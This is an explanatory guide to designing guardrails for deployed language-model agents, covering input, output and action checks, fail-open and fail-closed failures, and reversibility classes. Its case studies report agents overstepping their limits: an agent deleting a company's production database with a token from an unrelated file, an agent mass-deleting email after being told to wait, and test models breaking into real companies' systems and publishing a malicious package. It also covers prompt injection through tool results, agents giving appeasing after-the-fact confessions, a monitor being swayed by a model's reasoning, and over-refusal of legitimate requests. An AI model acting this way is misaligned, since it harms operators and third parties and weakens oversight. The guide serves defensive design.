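# Designing guardrails for a deployed language model: checks on input, output and actions

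## What guardrails are and where they sit around a model

A guardrail is a check outside a language model that can block, change, delay or escalate what enters the model, what leaves it, or what other software does on its behalf. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of writing to produce text in response to text. Companies use these models in customer service, programming and office work, and many deployments let the model cancel bookings, send emails or change records as well as answer questions. Models sometimes make mistakes on their own, and sometimes outsiders trick them into making mistakes. Guardrails are meant to stop these errors before they do damage.

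Definitions of "guardrail" vary. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) uses the word only for tools that screen a model's inputs and outputs, and classes software that decides whether to allow an agent's actions as gateways and access control. Microsoft's documentation for its Foundry platform counts checks on actions as guardrails too. The broader definition is more useful to a designer, because a system that takes actions usually needs both kinds of check, and the two miss different problems.

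### The model, the harness and the tool call

An agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists an agent's core components as a model, tools and the instructions that define its behaviour. The instructions usually go in a system prompt, which is text that comes before the conversation every time the model runs. The harness is the ordinary software around these components that assembles the model's input (the system prompt, the conversation so far and any documents it needs) and carries out its tool calls.

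A tool call is a structured request from the model for software to do something, such as read a file or issue a refund. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that "the model never runs anything on its own." The model emits the name of a tool and a set of arguments, the operator's code runs the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation. The model then either requests another tool or writes its answer. Until the operator's code runs the operation, the action exists only as structured text, and software can still refuse it. Some tools, such as web search, are an exception because they run on Anthropic's own servers, and the operation has usually finished before the operator's code receives anything to inspect.

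### Why training and instructions are not guardrails

Training changes the model itself, so its effects apply in every deployment. Good training reduces bad proposals but does not eliminate them. *AgentTrust* (2026) describes an external check as complementary to training because it needs no retraining and catches mistakes that the trained model still makes.

A system prompt gives the model a particular operator's instructions, and it does affect the model's behaviour. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave coding agents harmless tasks and counted how often they did something outside the task, such as deleting a file nobody had mentioned. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code overstepped in none of the paired scenarios when the prompt spelled out what it had permission to touch, and in 17.1% when that passage was removed and everything else stayed the same. Qu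 and colleagues attribute the zero to the agent matching its behaviour to the prompt's wording. An operator cannot write out every boundary in advance, so the result does not prove that a prompt can control an agent.

*From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls rules of this sort "Pretty Please" requests. They guide the model but don't guarantee compliance, and they are a poor choice for any rule concrete enough for code to enforce. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) tested a customer-service agent for a simulated airline. The agent's instructions contained the airline's policy, but its tools carried out any well-formed call, even if the policy forbade it. With a small, cheap model (gpt-4o-mini), 78% of the observed failures left the database wrong without any tool reporting an error. For example, the agent could cancel a non-refundable booking and report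 success. A newer model, gpt-5.2, completed far more of the tasks, but in 43 of 250 runs it proposed at least one change that Reddy and colleagues' code checks rejected.

### One refund, from request to reply

Suppose an online shop has a customer-service agent that answers policy questions, looks up orders, issues refunds and closes accounts. The shop and all its figures are invented.

A customer writes that a jacket arrived torn and asks for a refund. An input check, which is a guardrail on anything the model is about to read, scans the message for abuse and for attempts to override the shop's instructions. It finds nothing, so the harness passes the message to the model with the system prompt. The model cannot decide on the refund yet, so it emits a tool call to look up the order. The harness runs the lookup and gets back a record of one €80 jacket, delivered 12 days ago, with a free-text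 note from the courier.

That record, like every other tool result, is new input, so the input check runs again on it. The courier's note can hold anything somebody typed into it, including a prompt injection, which is text meant to redirect the model, planted in material it reads. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists webpages, documents, emails, database entries and tool outputs among the places where attackers can hide such text. A shop that checked only the customer's message would leave most of what its model reads unchecked.

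The model now proposes a refund of €80 on this order. An action check, which is a guardrail on a proposed tool call before it takes effect, uses the shop's database to confirm that the order belongs to the customer in this conversation, that the customer paid at least €80 for it, that nobody has already refunded it, and that the delivery date falls within the shop's 30-day limit. This kind of action check is called a precondition check because software tests the conditions against current records just before the action runs. All four conditions hold, so the refund tool moves the money.

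The payment service returns a confirmation, which is also new input, and the model drafts a reply. An output check is a guardrail that examines text or data from the model before a person or program uses it. Here it compares the amount in the draft with the amount in the confirmation and looks for other customers' details before the customer gets the message.

Microsoft's Foundry platform can run checks at four points on this route: user input, tool call, tool response and output. An operator has to configure them deliberately. In one setup Microsoft describes, an agent has its own guardrail with controls on only the user's input and the final output. That guardrail overrides the one on the underlying model, so the tool calls and tool responses go unscanned. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* warns of a similar gap when several agents share a job, because input guardrails run only for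 the first agent in the chain and output guardrails only for the agent that writes the final answer. OpenAI advises putting the validation next to the tool that creates the side effect.

A check can inspect only what passes through it. Toyoda and colleagues point out that an agent able to run code may open a network connection directly, bypassing the gateway that inspects its tool calls. The shop's agent has a few narrow tools and cannot run code, which keeps this problem small.

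### Four causes of a dangerous action

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes a feature in which a second model approves a coding agent's commands. The article's threat model, which applies well beyond coding, lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action: overeagerness, an honest mistake, prompt injection and a misaligned model.

An overeager agent understands the goal but goes further than the person would approve, for instance by using a password it happened to come across. In the shop, a customer might ask for a refund and the agent might also close the account, having concluded that an unhappy customer no longer needs it. How often this happens depends heavily on the harness. In tests by Qu and colleagues, the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, overstepped in 1.1% of runs in one harness and 27.7% in another, and rates were lowest in the harness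 that asks before it continues.

An agent makes an honest mistake when it misjudges the blast radius, which is everything a single action or credential can affect if someone misuses it. Anthropic's example is an agent that assumes a shared resource is a test copy. The shop's agent might confuse two similar orders and refund the wrong one, or close the account of another customer with the same name.

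In prompt injection, the wrong idea comes from an attacker. The courier's note contains an instruction to send the refund to a different card, and the agent follows it. Wang and colleagues observe that the danger depends more on what a text influences than on what it contains. A page may be safe to summarise but become unsafe when the agent uses a sentence in it to decide who receives an email.

A misaligned model, in the standard case, pursues a goal of its own. In the shop example, such an agent would issue refunds for a purpose that neither the shop nor the customer gave it. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that it was not seeing this in practice, though it tested for such behavior in every model it released.

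In all four cases, Anthropic's defence is to block the action. The cause makes little difference once the model has issued a dangerous call, but it does affect where a check could detect the problem.

| Cause | Input check | Action check | Output check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overeagerness | Nothing to find: the request is harmless | Good chance, if the check compares the call with what the customer asked for | Too late for the action, though the reply may reveal it |
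| Honest mistake | Usually nothing to find | Good chance, if the check consults facts that the model lacked or misread | Little chance: the reply repeats the mistake |
| Prompt injection | Best chance of catching the planted text itself | Can stop the resulting call even when the planted text got through | Can stop private data or a planted link in the reply |
| Misaligned model | Nothing to find: the cause lies in the model | Can stop a call that breaks a rule, whatever lies behind it | Weak: the reply may mislead |

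The conditions in the action column are hard to meet. *PolicyGuard* (2026) criticizes existing guards for deciding from the tool call alone, without access to the dialogue. Such a guard cannot tell whether the customer requested an account closure or the agent added it. Checks that classify text have a different weakness. *AgentTrust* notes that Llama Guard, a widely used model that sorts text into categories of harm, classifies a command to delete an entire disk based on the words around it rather than on the fact that the deletion is irreversible.

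The honest mistake is the hardest of the four to notice early, because the input looks normal. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, Wu and Gong (2026) built 60 risky office tasks around this problem, with 60 safe ones for comparison. The user is cooperative in every task, and the tool results contain ordinary business data with no warning labels. In one, the user asks the agent to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer. The folder also holds a "Team Reference Sheet", actually a headcount-planning document that the personnel department had stored there temporarily. The five models tested broke company policy in 90% to 98% of the risky tasks, and an input check would have found no hostile phrase in any of them. Adding the company's general rules to the system prompt cut the overall share from 95.3% to 40.7%, but one model still broke policy in 85% of the tasks.

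These rates are weak evidence about ordinary offices, because Wu and Gong deliberately hid the deciding fact in every risky task, and their standard prompt told the models to be proactive and not to ask unnecessary questions. But in ordinary offices also, if the fact that makes an action wrong is in a database the model never read, inspecting the text will not reliably reveal it. A check with access to the complete records did much better, catching 267 of the 304 violations in the recorded runs.

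### How a check itself goes wrong

A false negative is a bad case that a check lets through, such as an unusually worded injection in the courier's note that gets past the shop's input check. The false-negative rate is the share of bad cases that get through. A false positive is a good case that a check blocks, such as a customer's question about whether a drain cleaner is poisonous to cats, which a filter stops because of the word "poisonous". The false-positive rate is the share of good cases that the check blocks.

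A guardrail's false-positive and false-negative rates can differ widely. Wu and Gong also tried a simple content check, meant as a reference point and not as a rival to commercial products. It searched visible text for sums of money and for words such as "salary" or "pricing". It blocked only 5 of 296 safe runs (a false-positive rate of 1.7%) but missed 182 of 304 violations (a false-negative rate of about 60%). A team that judged the check only by complaints about blocked work would overrate it.

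Checks can also crash, time out or return nonsense, so the harness needs a rule for handling these failures. A guardrail fails closed if it refuses the case when a check breaks or cannot decide, and fails open if it lets the case through. The guard in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) fails closed. A second model answers "allow" or "block" before each tool call, and an invalid answer, an error or a timeout stops the call. The content filter that Microsoft documents for its Azure models fails open. If the filter is down or too slow, the request completes without filtering, and the application can detect this only by checking the response for an error message.

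The default setting in OpenAI's Guardrails library is called "Fail-Safe Mode", but according to OpenAI's *Quickstart* it treats a guardrail that could not run as one that found nothing. An operator who wants an error instead has to switch on "Fail-Secure Mode". Failing open can be a reasonable choice. Reddy and colleagues chose it for their airline checks so that a bug in a check would not block legitimate work. It would do almost no harm on a question about opening hours, but on the shop's refund tool it would let a database error switch off the rule that protects the money.

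### Why unattended actions decide the design

When an agent takes a wrong action, the action takes effect before anyone can question it. If a shop's agent tells a customer that the return period is 60 days when it is 30, the customer may doubt the answer, look at the policy page or ask again, and staff can correct it. But if the agent closes the wrong account, the account is gone by the time anyone reads the reply.

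An unattended action is one that the system carries out without a person approving it first, so nobody can catch a model's error before it takes effect. Agents' greater autonomy makes it harder for people to step in before a failure causes harm, according to the International AI Safety Report 2026, as summarized in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. The worst case is an unattended action that is also irreversible, meaning that those responsible cannot restore the earlier state with the means they have. Qu and colleagues cite a coding agent that in 2026 erased the production database of the company PocketOS along with the backup on the same volume. The design of the shop's guardrails therefore starts with the tools that move money and close accounts, and with deciding which calls to them may run without approval.

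## How a wrong belief becomes an irreversible action

In 2026 several agents did damage by acting on a wrong belief that no attacker had planted. A coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database, a personal assistant began clearing out its owner's inbox, and four of Anthropic's models broke into real computer systems during tests. In each case the agent relied on an assumption that nobody had checked, it had enough access to act on it, and the people responsible could not easily undo the damage. Removing any one of these conditions either prevents the damage or makes it repairable.

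A "belief" here is any assumption an agent acts on, which is different from what the agent writes about its beliefs. Anthropic treated the two as the same in its account of its incidents and later had to correct it.

### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted production data belonging to PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion a day later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. PocketOS was using Cursor, a programming tool, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, and it kept its data with the hosting provider Railway. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate version of the software where developers test changes before customers see them. It ran into a credential mismatch,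 a problem with the keys that let one piece of software into another. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage on Railway's servers.

To do that, it needed an API token, a digital key that lets a program give commands to a service. The agent found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway accepted it for every operation, including deleting volumes. Railway's interface for programs did not require confirmation, and within nine seconds a single request from the agent had deleted the volume with the live data. The backups that Crane knew about were on the same volume and were deleted with it. The newest copy he could restore was three months old.

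The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived to collect rental cars and PocketOS's clients had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the clients rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. He wrote that more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

On Sunday, Crane announced that Railway's chief executive had stepped in and restored all the deleted data within 30 minutes, according to Leib (2026) in the ABC News report *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. The 30 minutes are counted from when the two men made contact, not from the deletion.

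PocketOS could not restore the three months of deleted data by itself, but Railway could, because it keeps "disaster backups" at another site. Crane's post shows no sign that he knew about these backups, and if he didn't, PocketOS could not have planned around them. Others may have lost their data for good. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent with access to a production server that wiped a finished season and months of work.

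### The founder's account and the provider's

Railway employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave the company's version in the post *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. It describes the same sequence of events as Crane's version. The agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume without being told to.

Crane writes that nobody can restrict Railway's tokens by operation, environment or resource, so each one is in effect a master key. Abdelwahab replies that tokens could be limited to one workspace, one project or even one environment, and that PocketOS's token had the broadest scope available. He concedes that Railway's set-up process did not make the choice obvious, and that the easiest route produced a token with more access than the work required.

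Both may be partly right. The narrower tokens Abdelwahab lists limit where a key works. Apart from a sign-in method for third-party apps, he mentions no way to limit a key to one kind of operation, such as changing domains. A token for staging alone would have prevented the deletion, but a token for the live environment, where a company is most likely to need domain changes, might still have allowed it.

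The missing confirmation is less disputed. When a person deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard, Railway waited 48 hours before erasing it. Its API erased the volume at once because automated scripts had always used it that way, though Railway has since added the same delay there. At the time, only people using the dashboard had that protection, and Crane made much the same point when he told ABC News that "every tool we've built is for a human in the loop."

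Each side also has an interest in blaming others. Crane calls the event a failure by Cursor and Railway, but his own company had left a powerful key in a file that the agent could read. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, attributed the event to a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permissioned token, but Railway's interface carried out the command on the first request.

### Why the agent's confession is weak evidence

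After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. The agent replied that it had guessed that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging, and that it had not checked whether several environments shared the volume. It also wrote, "I violated every principle I was given." Crane presents this reply as the agent's own account of what it did.

The reply is also the only source for the guess about staging. The request that Crane published shows which volume the agent deleted, but not why. The agent may have assumed that the volume belonged to staging, or it may never have considered the question. The usual account, that a wrong guess led to the deletion, is plausible, but it relies on what the agent wrote afterwards in answer to a question that invited an admission.

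A model that has to explain a disaster can use the record of its actions and its written rules to list the rules it broke, without any access to what caused those actions. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* adds that such systems generate text from patterns in their training and from the conversation so far, and that earlier studies found that they tend to appease the user. Other agents have apologized in the same tone. One that erased a law professor's teaching materials wrote "I deleted your files through my own carelessness," according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*.

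In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models judged which answer came from a 17-year-old, learned the truth and then explained themselves, over 603 sessions. The model that described its own bias most fluently was also the most strongly influenced by it. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) calls generated explanations an unreliable way to find out whether an agent read its evidence correctly, and instead changes the input and observes the decision.

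One part of the confession has outside support. Crane confirms that the rules the agent recited are consistent with Cursor's published instructions and with his own project's, so the agent probably had them and they did not stop it. A stricter version of the rule against guessing therefore seems unlikely to help. The rule the agent quoted on destructive commands was also narrower than the confession suggests. It covered git, a program for tracking versions of files, and the agent extended it to storage volumes when explaining itself afterwards.

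### An instruction lost from an inbox

Two months before the PocketOS deletion, another agent acted against an instruction that was probably no longer in its context. Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on a computer in her home. She asked it to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she said so. But it began mass-deleting her mail. Screenshots reproduced by Willison (2026) show her ordering it to stop three times in three minutes while it kept issuing commands. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

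Fortune (2026) reported that the same workflow had behaved well for weeks on a small test inbox. According to Yue, her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which replaces a long conversation with a summary to make room for more, and the summary left out her instruction. The agent then acted as if it had permission.

That diagnosis is Yue's own, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), but researchers have since reproduced the mechanism. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) describes an experiment modelled on reports of the incident. The agent obeyed the instruction "don't act until I tell you to" before compaction, but when the user prompted it to continue afterwards, it deleted 10 emails without approval. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that, in longer runs, an average of about one of three rules was missing after the first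 compaction and about two after the tenth. In records of real programming sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to avoid six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

This makes the fault hard to spot, because the agent retains its task and keeps doing it competently. *Governance Decay* (2026) proposes "Constraint Pinning", which keeps summarization from removing the rules. The damage to Yue's inbox may have been smaller than the headlines implied, because the commands in her screenshots move mail to the trash, where most mail services let people retrieve it for a while.

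### Anthropic's four incidents

The agents in these incidents were doing capture-the-flag exercises, cybersecurity tests in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machines and find a hidden piece of information. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but they did, because the test environment, built by an outside firm, was misconfigured. None of the prompts listed which systems the models were allowed to attack.

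Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public registry for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it within the hour before PyPI removed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a real security company's database. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. In the run Anthropic studied most closely, it downloaded user records and deleted an account. When the test environment shut down an internal research model's target machine, the model went looking for it and broke into an unrelated organization's system. It stopped when it recognized a real company's name. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target and tried to abandon the task, but the command for giving up did not work. It tried seven more times, and between attempts it got into a third party's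 machine and read one person's private information.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, before the company had found the Opus 4.6 case, attributed the incidents to a false belief. The models thought, "arguably reasonably", that everything they could reach was part of the exercise, because the prompt had said so. Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", and was somewhat reassured that the research model, its newest, had stopped by itself.

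On 9 September Anthropic withdrew much of this, writing that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. Its new diagnosis was biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, and recklessness, a readiness to pursue the task even where that could cause harm.

Part of the support for this comes from a test in which fresh copies of Mythos 5 saw each tool result by itself. They judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5's written reasoning clearly treated new evidence as real in only three places, about 1% of its actions. In one of them, it noted that the bot protection on PyPI's registration page "smells like the REAL internet". In its next step it wrote that publishing the package on the real registry would be a genuine attack and "not okay", but then concluded that it was fairly confident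 the internet was simulated. The model could recognize signs of a real system, but it rarely did so during a task that depended on the system being simulated.

Anthropic also changed the evidence the models saw and reran them from chosen points in the original transcripts. If a false belief had caused the harmful actions, correcting it should have prevented them.

| Model | What Anthropic changed | What happened |
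|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added signs of a real network, such as genuine certificate details | It wrote that the target might be real in 88% of reruns, up from 11%, but acted outside its test environment about as often as before (roughly 45%) |
| Mythos 5 | Added one line stating outright that the host was on the public internet | It never uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so |
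| Research model | Replaced the real company's name with a fictional one | It backed off in 0% of reruns, against 5.5% with the real name |
| Research model | Began its reasoning with a statement that the company was real | It backed off in every rerun |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing that the target was a long-established business | It acted against the target in 67% of reruns, against 69% before |
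| Opus 4.7 | Added a banner saying that access was not permitted | It acted in 23%, almost always only to read |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a note from the operator forbidding access | It stopped entirely |

Better evidence changed what Mythos 5 wrote far more than what it did. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in small text-based grid worlds, where some failures came from how the agent turned information into action rather than from a lack of information. Opus 4.7 does not fit the July story. It knew that the company was real, but it had not tested its belief that it had permission. Once the evidence contradicted that belief, its behaviour changed sharply.

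The research model's restraint, which had reassured Anthropic in July, now looks like luck, because when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only about one time in eighteen.

Anthropic's follow-up questions showed that a model's account of itself can change depending on what it is asked and how. When asked whether it had authorization, Opus 4.7 answered yes in 75% of samples. When then asked who had granted it and whether it covered a real company's live system, it answered every time that it had no authorization. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to an ordinary question, and in 27% when the question came as a private note that operators would not read. The PocketOS agent's confession was also an answer to one question in one wording, so a different question might have produced a different account.

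When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in the task were in scope, the model stopped at once in 90% of reruns if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if it had taken three turns since. The full reminder was still in its context, so compaction did not cause the drop. An instruction at the start of a long task is therefore a poor substitute for a check just before each risky action.

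These experiments have limits. The reruns began from transcripts already full of the model's own bad decisions, another model simulated the outside systems' replies in the longer reruns, and models graded most of the results. Anthropic trusts differences between conditions more than any single rate. It also looked for hidden doubts in the models' internal activity, and calls those findings only weakly suggestive. It has not yet studied the Opus 4.6 incident in the same depth. METR, an independent evaluator, has agreed to investigate all four incidents.

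The July remedy still applies to guardrail design, though, despite the new diagnosis. Anthropic still thinks none of this would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended, and isolation works whether a model is mistaken, biased or reckless. The September findings are a reason not to rely on the easier remedy of giving the agent better information and trusting it to draw the right conclusion. They are also a reason for reviewers not to take an agent's reasoning at face value, since one of Anthropic's own monitors was persuaded by the reasoning of Mythos 5.

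### DeputyBench: acting before checking

Incident reports cannot show how common a failure is, because people write up the cases that end badly. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) measured one failure under controlled conditions. In this failure, long known in computer security as the confused deputy problem, an agent with broad access to a company's systems uses that access for someone who is not entitled to the result. The person asking may be honest, and the tool results contain no planted instructions.

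Each task comes as a pair of simulated companies, or worlds. In one example, an employee asks the agent to pay an invoice to a new recipient. Company policy requires somebody to verify the recipient first, and the recipient's bank record is confidential until then. The verification has succeeded in the authorized world and failed in the unauthorized one. Everything else is the same, including the request, tools, policies and other records, so the agent cannot tell which world it is in until it looks up the verification. To pass the pair, it must complete the payment in the authorized world without causing harm, and avoid all violations in the unauthorized one. An agent that always refuses or always agrees therefore fails. Software scores the runs from the log of tool calls and the final state of the records.

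Reading a record can also be a violation. Suppose the agent opens the bank record while it looks up the policy, then finds that the verification failed and refuses to pay. The refusal is correct, but the agent has already read a record it wasn't allowed to read.

Zhao and Lin ran 11 model configurations on 100 such tasks. The best, GPT 6.2 Astra, passed 59.8% of the pairs, statistically tied with Gemini 4 Neon at 59.3%. The weakest passed 10.3%. The two leaders failed in different ways. Neon never made a forbidden payment, change or disclosure, but it opened protected records too early in 34.3% of the unauthorized worlds. Astra rarely did that, but it refused or put off 31.8% of legitimate requests. On the 58 tasks that didn't restrict reading, Neon passed 94.8% and Astra 50.9%. On the 42 that did, Astra passed 72.2% and Neon 10.3%. A company should use these differences, not just the overall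 scores, to decide which model to use for which job.

Zhao and Lin then traced where each of the 1,115 violations in the unauthorized worlds began. Premature reads of protected records made up 78.3%, and four in five of those came at the agent's first step. Another 12.4% were payments, changes or disclosures that the agent made before it had enough evidence. Only 9.3% were wrong decisions by an agent that had gathered sufficient evidence. In the authorized worlds, two thirds of the failures came from agents that never looked at the deciding record. Models failed much more often by acting before they had the facts, or by giving up without looking for them, than by misjudging facts they had.

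The exact shares depend on the benchmark's composition. After probing what models found hard, Zhao and Lin added many tasks that restrict reading. Their earliest tasks have no such restriction, and every violation on them came at a later stage. Zhao and Lin also chose to count an early read as a violation even when the agent then refuses the request. Not counting those reads would raise several models' scores by more than 30 points. They defend the choice by arguing that reading a confidential file is irreversible.

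To find out why agents read too early, Zhao and Lin wrote a separate set of 24 tasks and froze it before any of the four tested models saw it. On the 12 tasks that did not restrict reading, all four models passed every pair, so they could find scattered facts and apply a rule to them. On the 12 that restricted reading, success ranged from 30.6% to 86.1%. Zhao and Lin then added a checklist of about sixty words that named the relevant policy and the conditions to confirm, without revealing whether those conditions held. Success rose to between 97.2% and 100%. The models could already apply the rule. When they failed, it was because they had not recognized in time that there was a rule to look for.

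This is encouraging, but the test was small, and over the full 24 tasks only one of the four models' gains remains significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The checklist was also specific to each task, so somebody had to know in advance which rules applied, which the agents had failed to work out. Zhao and Lin did not test a general instruction to check authorization first. Checklists are practical for an online shop's agent, whose designer can list the conditions for each of its few tools, but not for a general-purpose office assistant that may face thousands of kinds of request.

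### Which condition a designer could have removed

| Case | Test the belief | Take away the power | Provide a way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Look up which environment a volume serves before deleting it | Keep broad tokens out of files the agent can read | Store a backup elsewhere; delay deletion |
| OpenClaw inbox | Keep the "don't act" rule outside the text that compaction summarizes | Give read-only access, since the task was to make suggestions | The trash offers one; a stop command that works would limit the loss |
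| Anthropic's tests | Name the systems in scope; confirm the isolation before starting | Cut off the internet | None: the systems belonged to other people |
| DeputyBench | Name the conditions to check before opening a record | Have the record system refuse until the condition holds | None for a premature read |

A designer could have removed the agent's power to do the damage in all four cases, and in the three real ones this would not have hindered the task. PocketOS's agent did not need a key to production for a job in staging, and Yue's did not need permission to delete. Testing the belief is less dependable when the agent does it. PocketOS's agent acted on a guess despite rules against doing so, and Mythos 5 explained away most of what it saw. Testing works better when software makes the comparison, because looking up which environment a volume serves gives the same result however sure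 the agent is. A way to undo the action is the least dependable of the three safeguards, since it has to exist before the accident and is often impossible once the effect reaches somebody else.

Some jobs require the power, however. The shop's agent needs a tool that moves money to issue refunds, so the shop has to test the belief behind each refund with a precondition check on the order, the amount and the date. The shop has more choice with account closures. The agent could file a request for staff to handle, which removes its power to close accounts, or it could deactivate the account for a month before it is erased, which leaves time to reverse a mistake.

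The order lookup is the easiest tool to overlook, because it changes nothing in the shop's database. If two customers share a name and the agent picks the wrong one, it reads a stranger's address and purchases, and may repeat them in its reply. The shop can prevent this by making the lookup return only the signed-in customer's orders, whatever order number the agent supplies.

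## Sorting the system's actions by whether they can be undone

Sorting an agent's actions by whether they can be undone takes four steps:

1. List every tool the agent can call, including those that only read.
2. List everything that a successful call changes, inside the company and outside it. A refund moves money, for example, and may also trigger an email to the customer.
3. For each effect, ask what would restore the earlier state, who could do it, and until when.
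4. Give the call a class, according to the effect that is hardest to undo.

Irreversible calls are probably a small share of what most agents do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers a sample of 998,481 tool calls from software that uses the company's models, and about 0.8% of them appeared to be irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer. Claude classified each call separately. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, so the share could be much higher in customer service. Even at 0.8%, an agent that makes 1,000 calls a day would take about eight irreversible actions.

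### The five Reversibility Classes

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, November 2026) sorts actions into five Reversibility Classes. The "actor" in the table is whoever would have to repair the damage using the access they already have.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the call changes nothing outside the agent | Act |
| R1, restorable | The actor puts the exact earlier state back | Act, then notify |
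| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited, predictable cost | Ask, or draw on a pre-approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort; this class also takes in changes to access, passwords, availability and physical things | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it, as with disclosed secrets or destroyed data | Never act without explicit authorization |

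R1 is the hardest class to justify, because exact restoration has three requirements. Somebody must have a full record of the prior state, from a version history or a copy saved before the action. The actor must already be able to write that state back without help. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change.

By this test, the PocketOS deletion was R3 at best, because only Railway could restore the data. The owner of a deleted email can move it out of the trash without help, so that deletion is R1 for as long as the mail service keeps the message.

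The distinction between restoring and compensating comes from databases, where a "saga" is a long transaction whose steps have compensating actions. Other schemes for agents use similar classes but place some actions differently. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) counts a sent email as compensable because the agent can send a correction, and *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) treats a mistaken notification the same way. Waghmare and Sufi put any deliberate delivery of content to outsiders in R4, since deleting the message does not make its readers forget it. A correction can fix a wrong delivery date, but it cannot undo the leak of an address. A designer who cannot predict what the messages will contain should therefore use the stricter rule.

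### Arguments and unknown tools

A tool's name is often not enough to classify a call. A file-editing tool may have a preview option that shows the proposed change without making it, so the same tool is R0 with one argument and in a higher class with another. Waghmare and Sufi first assign each tool the class of its broadest possible effect, then write rules that lower the class for particular arguments. If an argument is missing or matches no rule, the call stays in the higher class.

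A rule that lowers the class should recognise one specific harmless form, not just the absence of dangerous words. For example, a database query that begins with SELECT normally only reads data, but it can also call a function that changes data. Reviewers miss such details too. While Waghmare and Sufi were checking their own labels, an AI assistant recommended R0 for a tool that searches a web page because it overlooked an option that names an output file.

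A company can also lower an action's class by changing how it runs the tool. If the harness saves a copy of a private file before every edit, the edit may become R1. The harness has to confirm that the copy was saved before the edit goes ahead, and if the copy fails, the edit returns to its original class. The copy can restore the file, but it can't undo a payment, or an email that another program sends when the file changes.

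Unknown tools go into R4 because classifying a harmless tool too strictly makes someone answer an unnecessary question, but classifying a destructive tool too leniently may cause the company to lose its data.

Asking for approval before using any tool that isn't labelled safe would prevent many unapproved destructive actions, but it would also add many unnecessary questions. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside software. It paired destructive tools with 25 open-source applications and found that, with default settings, 60.7% of the pairs had no enforced human approval. That share would fall to 5.4% if every application asked about any tool without a label declaring it read-only or non-destructive. Under the same rule, the share of pairs in which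 the application asks about a tool that an automatic search had wrongly flagged as destructive would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%.

Classifying the tools by hand resolves most of these questions. An online shop with a handful of tools can do that in an afternoon, but an office assistant that connects to hundreds will need another source of labels.

### Labels from the tools' developers

MCP has its own labels, which let a developer state whether a tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether it is safe to repeat and whether it reaches outside systems. A tool without any labels is assumed to be destructive and to reach outside systems. The project's blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), describes all four labels as hints and warns against using them for enforcement, because an untrustworthy developer can label a tool read-only even if it deletes files.

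In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026), 58.8% of 2,766 tools had no labels. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, examined 98,291 tools and found that only 12.9% had a usable label for whether they were destructive. Far more tools had a value in that field, but the value is meaningless when the tool is also labeled read-only. None of the four labels can show that an action is compensable.

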